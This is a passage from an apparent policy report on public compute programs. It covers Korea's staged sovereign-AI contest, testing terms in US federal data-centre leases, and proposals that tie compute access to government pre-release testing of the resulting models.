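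The ministry also checked the other teams' technical reports and found that the teams had designed and trained their models themselves. Upstage and SK Telecom had faced complaints about how they credited earlier work. The experts treated the crediting as an ethical shortcoming that did not affect whether the two teams passed.

Relying on technical reports takes little effort, and it worked here because Naver was candid. A team that hid the origin of its weights would have been harder to catch, and the elimination gave future entrants a reason to write less informative reports. The ministry could reduce that incentive by requiring training logs and intermediate copies of the model, and by punishing concealment more heavily than the borrowing itself. After the dispute, it promised clearer rules, with scores that would depend on how much of the training a team had done. In the second round,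 experts scored the entries and also checked whether they met a minimum standard of independence.

After eliminating two teams, the ministry offered an empty place to any capable company, including those two. Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao all said they were not considering it. The Financial News, in *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026), reported that many in the industry thought the practical benefits were small compared with the risks of trying again. A second public failure could have hurt a company's reputation with customers, and Naver had its own chips. Motif, a start-up that had missed out on a place in 2025, joined instead. The ministry promised it the same resources and total development time as the other teams and was prepared to move the evaluation by about a month to allow for its late start.

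Naver's exclusion was a milder penalty because the company could still win other government projects. In September 2026, a consortium led by Naver Cloud won a separate one to build a cybersecurity model, as The Korea Herald reported in *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project*.

### The second cut

On 18 August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif and kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, listed the weights and the best score in each part:

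| Part of the evaluation | Points | Best score | Average of four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 25 | Motif, 11.9 | 9.48 |
| National Information Society Agency benchmark | 15 | SK Telecom, 13.4 | 13.05 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | LG AI Research, 29.5 | 28.75 |
| 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 | SK Telecom, 11.6 | 10.53 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | LG AI Research, 7.6 | 7.03 |

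The index in the first row combines several international benchmarks. Motif scored 47 on it, Upstage 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31, according to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth only about four points in the overall evaluation. The first and last teams were five points apart in the two user tests combined, enough to cancel that lead. Ryu said Motif's technology was world-class but its model had done less well on usability.

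Motif objected and asked for its detailed scores and the criteria behind them. The ministry had published the winner of each part but no team's total, because it said full results could harm the companies. The ministry dismissed the objection in September and said it would explain its reasons later. Withholding this information made it difficult for Motif, or anyone else, to check whether the ministry had applied its own conditions correctly.

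Before the result, Motif had agreed to supply models to a consortium led by KT in another government program, "AI for All", according to Edaily.

### What the ministry gains from stages

Until the last stage, the ministry can withhold the next grant of computing power from a team that breaks its promises. In the third stage, that grant was about 1,000 chips, worth about 40 billion won. The ministry also limits its losses by ceasing to pay for a team after six months if its model is poor. It can correct the rules between stages too, and has done so by adding a public test and giving more weight to independence and usability.

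But compliance does not guarantee the next tranche. Under an ordinary milestone contract, every team that meets the agreed terms continues, whereas in a contest a team is eliminated even if all of them comply. With four teams and three places, a compliant team of average quality had a 75% chance of continuing, so a tranche worth 40 billion won had an expected value of only 30 billion. This gives teams a strong reason to beat their rivals, but a weaker reason to spend money on a condition that earns few points, such as safety.

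The third stage began in September 2026 and runs until late January 2027, and the ministry expects to choose two finalists in mid-February. The finalists will keep their support until the end of 2027, with no further elimination planned. Unless their agreements allow the ministry to stop payments or reclaim money, it will have much less leverage over them during that final year, when they should have their most capable models.

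### What the stages cost

Short stages favour work that shows results within a few months. A team that wanted to try a new architecture, or spend a year on one very large training run, would have to go into an evaluation with a half-finished model and risk losing its chips. It could avoid this by training a smaller model that is ready on time. That is probably sensible for a newcomer, but it fits poorly with the aim of catching up with companies that plan their training runs over longer periods.

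Gaps between stages could also interrupt training. The three original teams had from January to June to develop their second models, according to DigitalToday, but the results came in August and the next stage began in September. If a team had to return its chips in the meantime, it would have had to save its work, pause training and set up again on the new allocation. A funder could avoid this by letting teams keep some of their chips until the evaluation was over, though it would pay a few weeks' rent on chips for the team that lost.

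During the second round, critics publicly suggested that some teams had tuned their models to the benchmark, a practice known as "benchmaxing". The ministry asked Artificial Analysis, the company behind the index, to investigate. It found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting (learning the answers to a test instead of the general skill), and the ministry left the scores unchanged. The finding rules out the crudest kind of cheating, but a team can still choose its training data and priorities to suit a known test. With 25 points at stake, some probably did.

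서 (2026) collected proposals for the third round in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University wanted the international index to count for no more than 20–30%, or to serve only as a pass mark, because otherwise the national budget would be spent optimising for a foreign leaderboard. If Lee meant a share of the total, the second round was already within that range. Lee also wanted measurable tests of usability, such as response time and running costs. Kim Jang-hyun of Sungkyunkwan University said the ministry should set specific targets and milestones in advance, so companies could prepare for them and accept the result.

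The ministry has found this difficult. On 2 October, about a month into the third stage, Ryu was still discussing the criteria with the three companies. He planned to have each company sign a statement, once the criteria were final, that it had understood them (이, 2026, *독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"*). Negotiating the criteria with the teams makes a later objection harder to sustain. But the companies then help design their own evaluation, and they spend part of a five-month stage without knowing exactly what will count.

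### A much larger program

Ryu said the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had led officials to doubt that the project was big enough. The government now plans a separate program for frontier models, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state investment that companies would have to match with private money. The state's share would include 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for training data, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). Ryu is aiming for a model close to China's best open ones because he thinks matching the richest American companies is unrealistic.

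The existing competition will continue, but its finalists will not automatically join the new program. The ministry is considering an incentive for them, partly because they entered the first competition with certain expectations, but it also wants to give outsiders a fair chance. It planned to invite applications to the new program in December 2026, two months before choosing the finalists. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubted that the existing competition would still be needed, because companies and public bodies would probably prefer a frontier model if one succeeded (Lee, 2026, in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

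Staged funding exposes developers to this kind of change because they hire people and design models expecting later tranches, while the government keeps the right to revise the target. If companies come to expect such revisions, they will value future tranches less, and the threat of withholding one will weaken. For now, though, the new money probably increases the ministry's influence. The planned state investment is more than 100 times the value of one team's chips in the third stage, so a company hoping for a share has good reason to stay on good terms with the ministry.

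The government also intends to invest for equity instead of simply lending chips. As a shareholder, it could keep some influence after the computing time runs out, for example through a board seat or a veto over the company's sale, if it negotiated those rights. As of October, the ministry had not decided on the ownership structure or the selection criteria. At the briefing, Ryu answered questions about money, eligibility and timing but did not mention a safety test before release, although the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had cited cybersecurity threats as one reason for the program. A model that can help defend Korean networks could probably help someone attack them too, so a testing condition would fit this program better than the current competition.

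## Security and testing terms in leases of US federal land

In January 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden issued Executive Order 14141, which offered AI companies federal land for data centres if they protected their model weights and cooperated with government testers. President Trump revoked the order six months later. The Department of Energy still offers land to data-centre companies, with strict rules on foreign ownership and cost, but its published terms contain much less about the models.

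### What leaseholders had to accept

The official text of the order, the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), was aimed at frontier developers. It sought data centres able to produce a model that roughly matched or surpassed the state of the art. The Departments of Defense and Energy would each try to find at least three sites, and the winning bidders would own what they built there. The main lease terms were:

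- **Security:** follow technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, including protection of model weights
- **Evaluation:** sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, on joint research and evaluations of models' national-security and other significant risks
- **Government use:** take part in recurring assessments of models developed on the site, and offer them to the government for national-security work on market terms or better
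- **Investors:** report who finances the site and the models, and exclude anyone the government rejects on security grounds
- **Power:** obtain enough new clean electricity to match the data centre's use hour by hour
- **Cost:** pay for everything, including environmental reviews, transmission lines, eventual demolition and the market value of the land
- **Access for others:** plan to offer spare computing power to start-ups and small firms on non-discriminatory terms

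Leaseholders also had to buy some advanced chips made in the United States or plan to start using them. The order did not require them to publish anything. Its selection criteria included bidders' plans to commercialise or deploy their intellectual property, including model weights.

The evaluation term covered any model that a company developed, modified, ran or stored at the site. But it did not require testing before release, and it gave the institute no power to delay or block a model. A memorandum of understanding is usually a statement of intent, so the term's effect would have depended largely on what each company agreed to in its memorandum.

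Whoever owned or operated the data centre had to sign. A property company that rented its site to an AI developer might have had no right to hand over the developer's model.

The term would have changed little for developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed voluntary testing agreements with the institute in August 2024. A lease could still have made it harder for them to withdraw, and it could have extended testing to developers that had no such agreement.

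### Why a site may be worth more than computing time

A frontier developer can rent chips from several suppliers but cannot easily buy an earlier connection to the electricity grid. *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, calls interconnection and transmission access the largest potential weaknesses of big new power projects.

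According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), private investors will put more than $100 billion into a planned 1.8-gigawatt campus at Paducah, a former uranium-enrichment plant in Kentucky. The department lists existing transmission capacity, water, fibre and available land among the site's attractions.

A large EU gigafactory is planned to use 150 megawatts for 100,000 H100-equivalents. At that ratio, 1.8 gigawatts would support 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which would rent for about $21 billion a year at $2 an hour each. Opening such a site a month earlier would provide about $1.75 billion worth of computing, before the cost of chips and electricity. A year's use of all 1,360 of NAIRR's H100-class chips would be worth about $24 million at the same rate. If federal land saves a developer even a few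 weeks, the government can bargain with something much more valuable than free computing time.

Federal land can also help a company get around local resistance. SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) reports that the administration is partly aiming to overcome growing local opposition. One of the two sites the government offered at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, is exempt from local zoning rules.

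Besides offering land, the 2025 order said the Energy Department would look for underused grid connections and agencies would try to issue all construction permits by the end of 2025. Some of this help only offset a disadvantage of federal land, because signing a federal lease triggers a review under the National Environmental Policy Act. A project on private land may avoid that review if it needs no federal approval or money.

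The value of a site also depends on what comes with it. In Idaho, the department offered land without access to its own power network, water rights or fibre connections, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*. A developer would have less reason to accept burdensome terms there than at Paducah. Even at Paducah, construction is not expected to finish until 2031, and Kentucky's utility regulator still has to approve the power agreement.

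### The revocation and the land offers since

Trump revoked Biden's order on 23 July 2025 with a new order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). In *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House said Biden's order would have burdened developers with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". The clean-power term was demanding, but the revocation also removed the terms on weight security and model evaluation.

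The new order promised loans, grants and tax incentives for large data centres and related projects. A day after Trump signed it, the Department of Energy chose four sites to offer to private companies. Its first request for bids, *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025), followed in September. The department therefore seems never to have signed a lease under the Biden terms.

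| Site | What the department offered | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | Up to 100,000 acres | Bids closed in November 2025 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | About 245 acres in two areas | Department turned down the bids for now |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | About 250–450 acres | Amentum chosen in July 2026 to negotiate a lease |
| Paducah, Kentucky | About 785 acres | Brookfield and NextEra chosen by July 2026 |

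The department also announced a project in March 2026 at Portsmouth, another former enrichment plant in Ohio, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department was still working to complete and sign the leases at Portsmouth and Paducah in late August.

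None of the companies named in the table is a frontier developer. Brookfield is an investment firm, NextEra is an energy company and Amentum is an engineering contractor. AI developers will probably be their customers rather than leaseholders.

### Which duties survive

The most detailed public terms are in the Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), the call for bids at Oak Ridge. The department has set those bids aside, but the document shows what the department wanted from a leaseholder after the revocation.

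| Subject | Biden order | Oak Ridge general lease requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Leaseholder follows security standards | No specific duty listed |
| Model evaluation | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | No duty listed |
| Foreign influence | Investor reporting and exclusions | US control, with checks throughout the lease |
| Electricity | New clean power, matched hourly | New generation of any type, on site or in the region |
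| Costs | Leaseholder pays | Leaseholder pays |

The foreign-influence checks are the strictest surviving security condition. Bidders need majority American ownership and control, and must report relevant changes within 15 business days. The department can require a person or company to leave the project, and can end the lease if it cannot sufficiently reduce a serious risk. Nobody can appeal its decision.

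These checks cover who controls the site, so they would not stop an American leaseholder or its customer from storing a valuable model carelessly. The department can also enter the property at reasonable times, but inspecting a building is different from testing a model inside it. The department's other security requirements apply to development and construction, and it could use them to demand better physical protection of the computers.

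The Department of Energy calls its list of lease requirements incomplete and reserves the right to add more, including any needed to comply with its own policies. A final lease could therefore include a testing condition, though the public announcements for Paducah and Savannah River do not mention one. The NNSA, the nuclear-weapons agency that manages the Savannah River project, says an agreement will depend on "safety and security evaluations" (NNSA, 2026), but it lists these alongside permits and does not refer to AI models.

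Under an existing clause, a leaseholder needs the department's written approval for any sublease, and the department may refuse for "any justifiable reason". If an AI developer wanted to sublease a building, the department could ask it to sign a testing agreement before approving the sublease. This would work less well for a developer that only rented computing time, because an ordinary cloud contract is probably not a sublease.

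At Oak Ridge, the Department of Energy planned to use its bargaining power mainly to raise money. The two most important selection factors, the financial return to the government and the bidder's financial strength, together outweighed all the others. A testing duty might lower what companies are willing to pay, so officials trying to maximise rent have a reason to leave it out.

A lease could enforce a testing duty for much longer than a grant of computing time could. The department expected sites to operate for at least ten years, and a developer might train many models in that time. If the lease ended early, the leaseholder might have to demolish its buildings at its own expense, or the government could keep them without paying. The threat of ending a lease is probably too severe to be credible over one late test report, especially at a site costing $100 billion. Smaller penalties, such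 as a fine or a ban on expansion, would be more useful.

### Partnerships with the national laboratories

The government was interested in getting computing power as well as rent from its tenants at Oak Ridge and in Idaho. The Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* describes the Oak Ridge offer as "more than a ground lease", because companies might also work with the national laboratories. At one of the two areas there, the department wanted projects that could meet some of Oak Ridge National Laboratory's computing needs from October 2028. In Idaho, applicants could discuss providing computing resources, according to *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025).

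Trump created the Genesis Mission, a larger partnership program, by executive order in November 2025 and told the Department of Energy to combine the laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one research platform. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The Genesis order requires the department to vet outside users and set strict cybersecurity rules for their use of the platform's data, models and computers. These users must also obey laws on classified information, privacy and export control. The department has to set policies on who owns and can commercialise the results. These terms protect the platform and the discoveries made with it. The order does not require partners to submit their own commercial models for testing before release, though an individual agreement could.

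The Department of Energy's national laboratories could ask for more from AI companies than the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) can, because they have restricted scientific data and nuclear expertise that a company cannot rent from a cloud provider. But the department also wants the companies' models and engineers, so a company could refuse a testing requirement and still have something to offer.

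### What the Constitution allows

The unconstitutional-conditions doctrine bars the US government from requiring people to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even one it could have refused them altogether. For AI developers, the most relevant right is freedom of speech. Two Supreme Court cases show roughly where the limit lies.

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld rules that barred federally funded family-planning projects from counselling patients about abortion. The government could decide which services its money paid for, and clinics could still discuss abortion in a separate program that used other funds.

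In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution to receive federal money for fighting HIV and AIDS. The rule controlled a group's speech outside the program, because a group cannot profess one belief when it spends federal money and another the rest of the time.

A lease could give a government institute four weeks to examine any model trained on the site before its release. This condition is probably lawful because it does not require the developer to express an opinion and covers only work done on the government's land. The government can also reasonably say that it is leasing the site for secure AI development and that testing is part of that purpose.

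The duty would be harder to defend in court if it covered every model the company makes, including those it trains on private land, or if the institute could forbid publication. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission to speak, and a developer could argue that publishing a model's weights is a form of speech. A duty to share the test results with the government and then wait a fixed time before publishing would be safer than a duty to obtain approval.

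The government can specify how a model it buys for its own staff should answer, much as it can specify the contents of a training manual. On the day Trump revoked the Biden order, he signed another that set political neutrality standards for language models bought by federal agencies. A lease that required a developer to meet the same standards in the version it sells to the public would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge.

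The government would reply that the public version of the model is produced at the leased site, so the condition applies only within the program. *Rust* gives this argument some support, provided the developer can train a different version elsewhere and publish that one freely. But a second frontier training run could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If the developer could afford only one, the lease terms would in practice govern the model's output for all users.

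Charging market rent weakens the government's argument further. In *Rust*, the government was paying for the service it wanted to define. A leaseholder that pays full price for land and builds everything with private money receives no obvious subsidy. Getting power and permits faster may still be a valuable benefit, but the government would find it harder to argue that it had paid for the model's answers.

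A court would probably be more sympathetic to a requirement that a model refuse to give instructions for making nerve gas, which has a clear security purpose, than to a requirement that it take the government's side in a political dispute. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they do.

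Agencies also need legal authority for the terms they impose. Perkins Coie says the Department of Energy's power to lease land comes from the Atomic Energy Act and, at Paducah, from a second law on property at sites that are closing or changing use. Congress wrote neither law with AI models in mind. A leaseholder could argue that terms about a model's behaviour have too little to do with the use of the land, although this argument would be weaker against a duty to guard model weights stored there.

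### How long the terms can last

Biden's order lasted 190 days. All its deadlines fell after he left office, so it depended on officials who worked for a president with different priorities. Trump could remove the terms just by signing an order because no company had yet agreed to them.

Signed leases would have lasted longer, since an executive order does not automatically rewrite an existing contract. But a lease protects a testing condition only while the government wants to enforce it. A new administration could stop asking for models to test, or agree with the leaseholder to delete the clause, and the leaseholder would have little reason to object.

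The AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025, while the order was still in force. A lease should therefore name the institute's legal successor and describe the tests, so that the developer still has somewhere to submit its model after a reorganisation.

The restrictions on foreign influence survived partly because both administrations wanted them. They also have some support in statute, since the Oak Ridge bidding rules draw on the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, in which Congress barred certain foreign-linked entities from some Energy Department funding and work. Congress could also require a testing agreement in every federal lease for a frontier data centre and make leaseholders extend it to their customers. A president who disliked that rule might enforce it weakly but could not revoke it by executive order.

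## Access in exchange for government testing of the resulting model

The published terms of the public compute programs in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and South Korea do not require users to let a government body test a model before release. Biden's lease order came closest to requiring this, but it left most of the details to a later memorandum. A workable testing condition would have to specify which models it covers, what triggers a test, who runs the test and with what access, how long it may take, and what happens after a bad result.

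### Published proposals

Few people have proposed making government testing of the resulting model a condition of access to compute, and several of them have worked together. The most detailed proposal is *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022). Heim and Anderljung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research group in Oxford, and were writing to the task force that designed NAIRR.

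Heim and Anderljung wanted developers' duties to grow with the amount of compute they received. A small project would describe its plans, sign a code of conduct and face occasional spot checks. A large one would follow the federal framework for managing AI risks, go through an extended review, and adopt policies on publication and use. It might also need an external audit or a red-team exercise, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Another option was to give a few dozen researchers early access and pay them for the flaws they found.

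They made the same recommendation to the British government five weeks later, in *Future of Compute Review* (2022). The British review did not adopt it. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2023), in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, complained that the review gave the risks of compute-intensive AI one short paragraph and no practical recommendations. The five signatories, who included Heim and Anderljung, wanted users of larger allocations to demonstrate responsible use or submit their systems to outside review.

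Other versions of this proposal are brief. GovAI's *Response to the OSTP Request for Information* sums up the idea as "more compute, more responsibility". Ho and King (2022), in *Feedback on the National Artificial Intelligence Research Task Force's Interim Report*, recommended tiered review of NAIRR proposals and their ethics. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access* suggests that advanced computing nations encourage responsible practices in exchange for public compute.

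Even Heim and Anderljung left open who would do the audit, how long it could take and whether a bad result would stop a release. Few objections to the idea have been published. Davies and Vipra, who favour exploring conditions of this kind, warn that overly restrictive ones could deter valuable research. They also note that many of the levers belong to research funders, universities and regulators rather than the compute program. Most other objections come from the wider debate about government testing of commercial models.

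### Which models the duty covers

If the contract covers only models that finish training on the public machine, Tern, the hypothetical start-up, would not have to submit its model for government testing if it finished training elsewhere. It could use 600,000 of its 700,000 GPU-hours on the public machine for free, then copy the weights to a commercial cloud and complete the run for $200,000.

A better rule would apply the testing duty to any model that the recipient develops from weights it trained with the allocation, even if it does the rest of the work elsewhere. That includes later fine-tuned versions, so the rule needs a limit. Tern might adjust its model for a new hospital every week, and nobody would gain from a month of testing each time. The rule could require another test only if Tern trained the model on a new kind of sensitive data, removed safeguards, or added more than, say,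 a tenth of the original compute.

The contract needs a separate clause for distillation, which means training a new model to imitate an existing model's answers. The new model can gain much of the existing model's ability without using any of its weights. The clause could cover any model that Tern, or a company under the same control, trains mainly on the first model's output. It could not bind unrelated developers who do the same, because they are not parties to the contract.

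A company could also spend its free hours on experiments, learn which data and settings work best, and then train the final model entirely on rented chips. To prevent this, the contract could cover the model described in the application wherever the company trains it. That seems fair if the company asked for the hours to build that model. A claim on everything the company later sells is much harder to justify if the public paid only for early experiments.

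Some developers can therefore avoid the test legitimately by paying for the whole final run themselves. This would cost Tern $1.4 million, so it has good reason to accept a four-week test. A frontier developer would hardly notice the loss of the free hours. Catching a company that secretly moves its weights is a separate enforcement problem.

### What triggers a test

Heim and Anderljung suggested setting thresholds as a fraction of the compute used to train the most advanced models. They chose compute because models generally become more capable with more of it, and because it is hard to predict how people will use a general model.

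A testing threshold set at 1% of Grok 4's training compute would be 5 × 10^24 operations. The first-stage allocation for one Korean team (1.3%) and the estimated prize in the EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge (1.8%) would exceed it, but the largest British allocation (0.4%) would not. If the threshold were tied to the largest training run, and that run grew fivefold in a year, in line with the recent trend, the threshold would rise to 2.5 × 10^25. The Korean and European models would then fall below it without having become any safer. A fixed threshold avoids this problem, but it covers more and more ordinary projects as computing gets cheaper.

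Compute is a particularly poor guide to the risks of specialised models. Heim and Anderljung acknowledged that leading protein-folding models need much less compute than language models, and wanted separate thresholds for different fields. In their British submission, they described scientists who had built an AI system for discovering drugs. When the scientists made it search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it identified several that it predicted would be deadlier than known chemical weapons.

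The alternative is to measure capability directly, but that requires some testing of every model to decide which ones need a full test. To keep this initial testing short, the host could run an automated screen of a few hundred questions or tasks on every finished model in a day or so, and send only the models with worrying results to the institute. It would probably work best to combine the approaches and fully test any model that exceeds the compute threshold, fails the screen, or was trained on listed data such as pathogen genomes.

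### The tester, the access and the deadline

A government with a testing institute would presumably use it to run the tests, but it should also consider who sets the standard. Under the framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the US government early access to their models. The National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence agency, oversees both the benchmark and the decision on which models meet it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, argues that this leaves no outsider to catch errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors because they do not depend on developers for money, with government agencies keeping the final decision. In a compute program, though, the funder would have to avoid any centre that also hosts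 the program's computer, since a host wants its projects to succeed.

The tester's access should match the planned release. If a company intends to keep its model on its own servers, the tester needs to query both the finished product and a version without its safeguards. If the company intends to publish the weights, the tester must also be able to fine-tune the model, because users will. An advantage of a public machine is that the weights are already on it, so the institute could work there without making a copy that someone might steal.

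A developer that lets the government test its model will want promises in return. Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lists the subjects such promises should cover: confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, and limits on use and disclosure. A compute contract could cover all of these subjects.

The order allows the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners, which is earlier than the 30 days before public release. In a compute contract, the 30 days could start when the testing institute has working access, and the developer would be free to release the model if the institute missed the deadline. Without this deadline, a backlog at the institute would delay every project in the program, without consequence for the institute.

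A bad result could have four consequences:

| Consequence | What the developer must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Consider the findings, then decide for itself | It can release the model unchanged |
| Delay | Wait for a fixed extra period | The model is just as dangerous afterwards |
| Mitigation | Fix the problem and return for another test | Users can undo many fixes once they have the weights |
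| Bar on release | Keep the model private | The developer needs an appeal, and US courts may object |

The right choice depends on the danger. A delay is useful if others can prepare in the meantime. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, a 60-day delay gives companies time to repair the flaws it finds, and the June order set up a clearinghouse to coordinate such repairs. A delay helps much less if a model helps people make a pathogen, since nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in 60 days.

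A complete bar also wastes whatever is useful in the model. Heim and Anderljung proposed that NAIRR host models itself and let researchers query them through an interface, with extra checks for the models most open to misuse. A funder could offer this arrangement after a bad test result and waive any duty to publish the weights. The university or company would still have something to show for its work, which should make it less inclined to dispute the finding.

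### A small medical model

A university uses 20,000 GPU-hours to train a model that detects fractures in X-rays. The run takes about 3 × 10^22 operations, one thirty-fifth as many as Tern's. The model outputs only the probability that a bone is broken.

This model could not plausibly help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon, and a security institute would learn nothing by spending four weeks testing it. The university should only have to fill in a short form on the training data, the compute and the kind of output before publishing.

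Heim and Anderljung suggested that NAIRR might be stricter with AI for high-risk uses, including health care. In health care, the danger is that the model misses fractures, or misses more of them in some groups of patients. A medical regulator is better placed to judge that than a security institute, and it would also look at how hospitals use the model.

However, a model should not be exempt just because it is small and medical. If the same university trained a model of the same size to design molecules, that model should get a full test because of what it produces.

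### A 400-billion-parameter open model

Suppose a company wins enough public compute to train a 400-billion-parameter language model and promises to publish the weights, as the EUROPA consortium has. Renting the same compute would cost about $12 million.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. The contract therefore has to require testing before publication, and should forbid the company from sharing the weights with partners in the meantime.

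The company could give the institute a half-trained version of the model. If that version could already provide too much information about making pathogens, the company could remove the relevant texts from the remaining data or start again, having used $6 million worth of compute instead of $12 million. An early test might miss abilities that appear later, so the institute would need to test the finished model too.

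At two bytes per parameter, the final weights take up 800 gigabytes, which fits on two ordinary eight-chip servers. Over the next 30 days, the testers would question the model, fine-tune it to remove its refusals, and question it again. They would also run the same tests on the best existing open models. If the new model gave an attacker no more help than those do, the company could publish it on schedule.

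If the model were clearly more dangerous, the company would have to retrain it without the dangerous material or agree to restricted access. The contract should list both options from the start.

### What the condition adds to existing routes

A testing condition is worth having only if it leads to tests that would not happen anyway. Governments and private evaluators already have several other ways to examine models.

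| Route | Models covered | Who tests | Power to stop or reverse a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Mainly the developer | The Commission can order a recall |
| US framework of June 2026 | Models that the NSA designates for their cyber capabilities | The federal government, if the developer agrees | None in the order itself |
| Agreements with government institutes | Models that the developer chooses to share | The institute | None |
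| Embedded evaluators | Models at Anthropic and OpenAI | Private organisations | None |
| Testing condition | Models from public compute above the trigger | A government body or its assessor | Whatever the contract provides |

Following the EU's code of practice is one way for developers to meet the EU AI Act's duties on models with systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign the code may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and must first send the EU's AI Office a report on its safety and security. They must also give enough independent evaluators free access to help with monitoring after release.

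Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about a model or access to it, and to order a recall. European developers above the threshold of 10^25 operations already have heavy duties, to which a testing condition would therefore add a routine government test before release. That test would be more useful for open models, since a recall cannot retrieve the copies people have made. The condition would add much more to the duties of developers below the threshold, who receive most public allocations.

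Trump's June order rules out mandatory licensing and covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities. Ten days after he signed it, the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, but in practice the entire public lost access until 1 July.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had asked for the limit. The broad launch was approved on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The article argues that the export controls were an implicit threat to any developer that refused to cooperate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion and calls the scheme involuntary preapproval.

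The administration finished the detailed framework in August but has kept it secret. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, published by The Information, reports that the administration withheld key documents even after reaching an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. A compute contract with published terms would be a considerable improvement, because a developer could read the rules before deciding whether to accept them. It would also cover biological and chemical risks. But it would not have applied to Anthropic or OpenAI in June, because neither trained its models on publicly provided compute.

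In May 2026 CAISI, the US testing office, reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the tests would focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Requiring government testing in exchange for public compute would add little for these five companies, because they already have testing agreements.

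The British experience shows how a contract could make government access to other developers' models more dependable. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get access to new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. The institute evidently did not lose access to OpenAI's models for good, because on 1 December it published test results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026). It had tested both models with their safeguards off, which normally requires the developer's help. Under a voluntary arrangement, developers can refuse that help each time, but a company that had signed a testing condition would be in breach if it refused.

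A British contract might still conflict with the American framework. If that framework does restrict sharing with foreign governments, a US company using British public compute could owe the British government its model but be unable to share it until the US government had finished testing it. The British contract would need to allow for this, for example by starting its 30 days later.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for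 publication delays.

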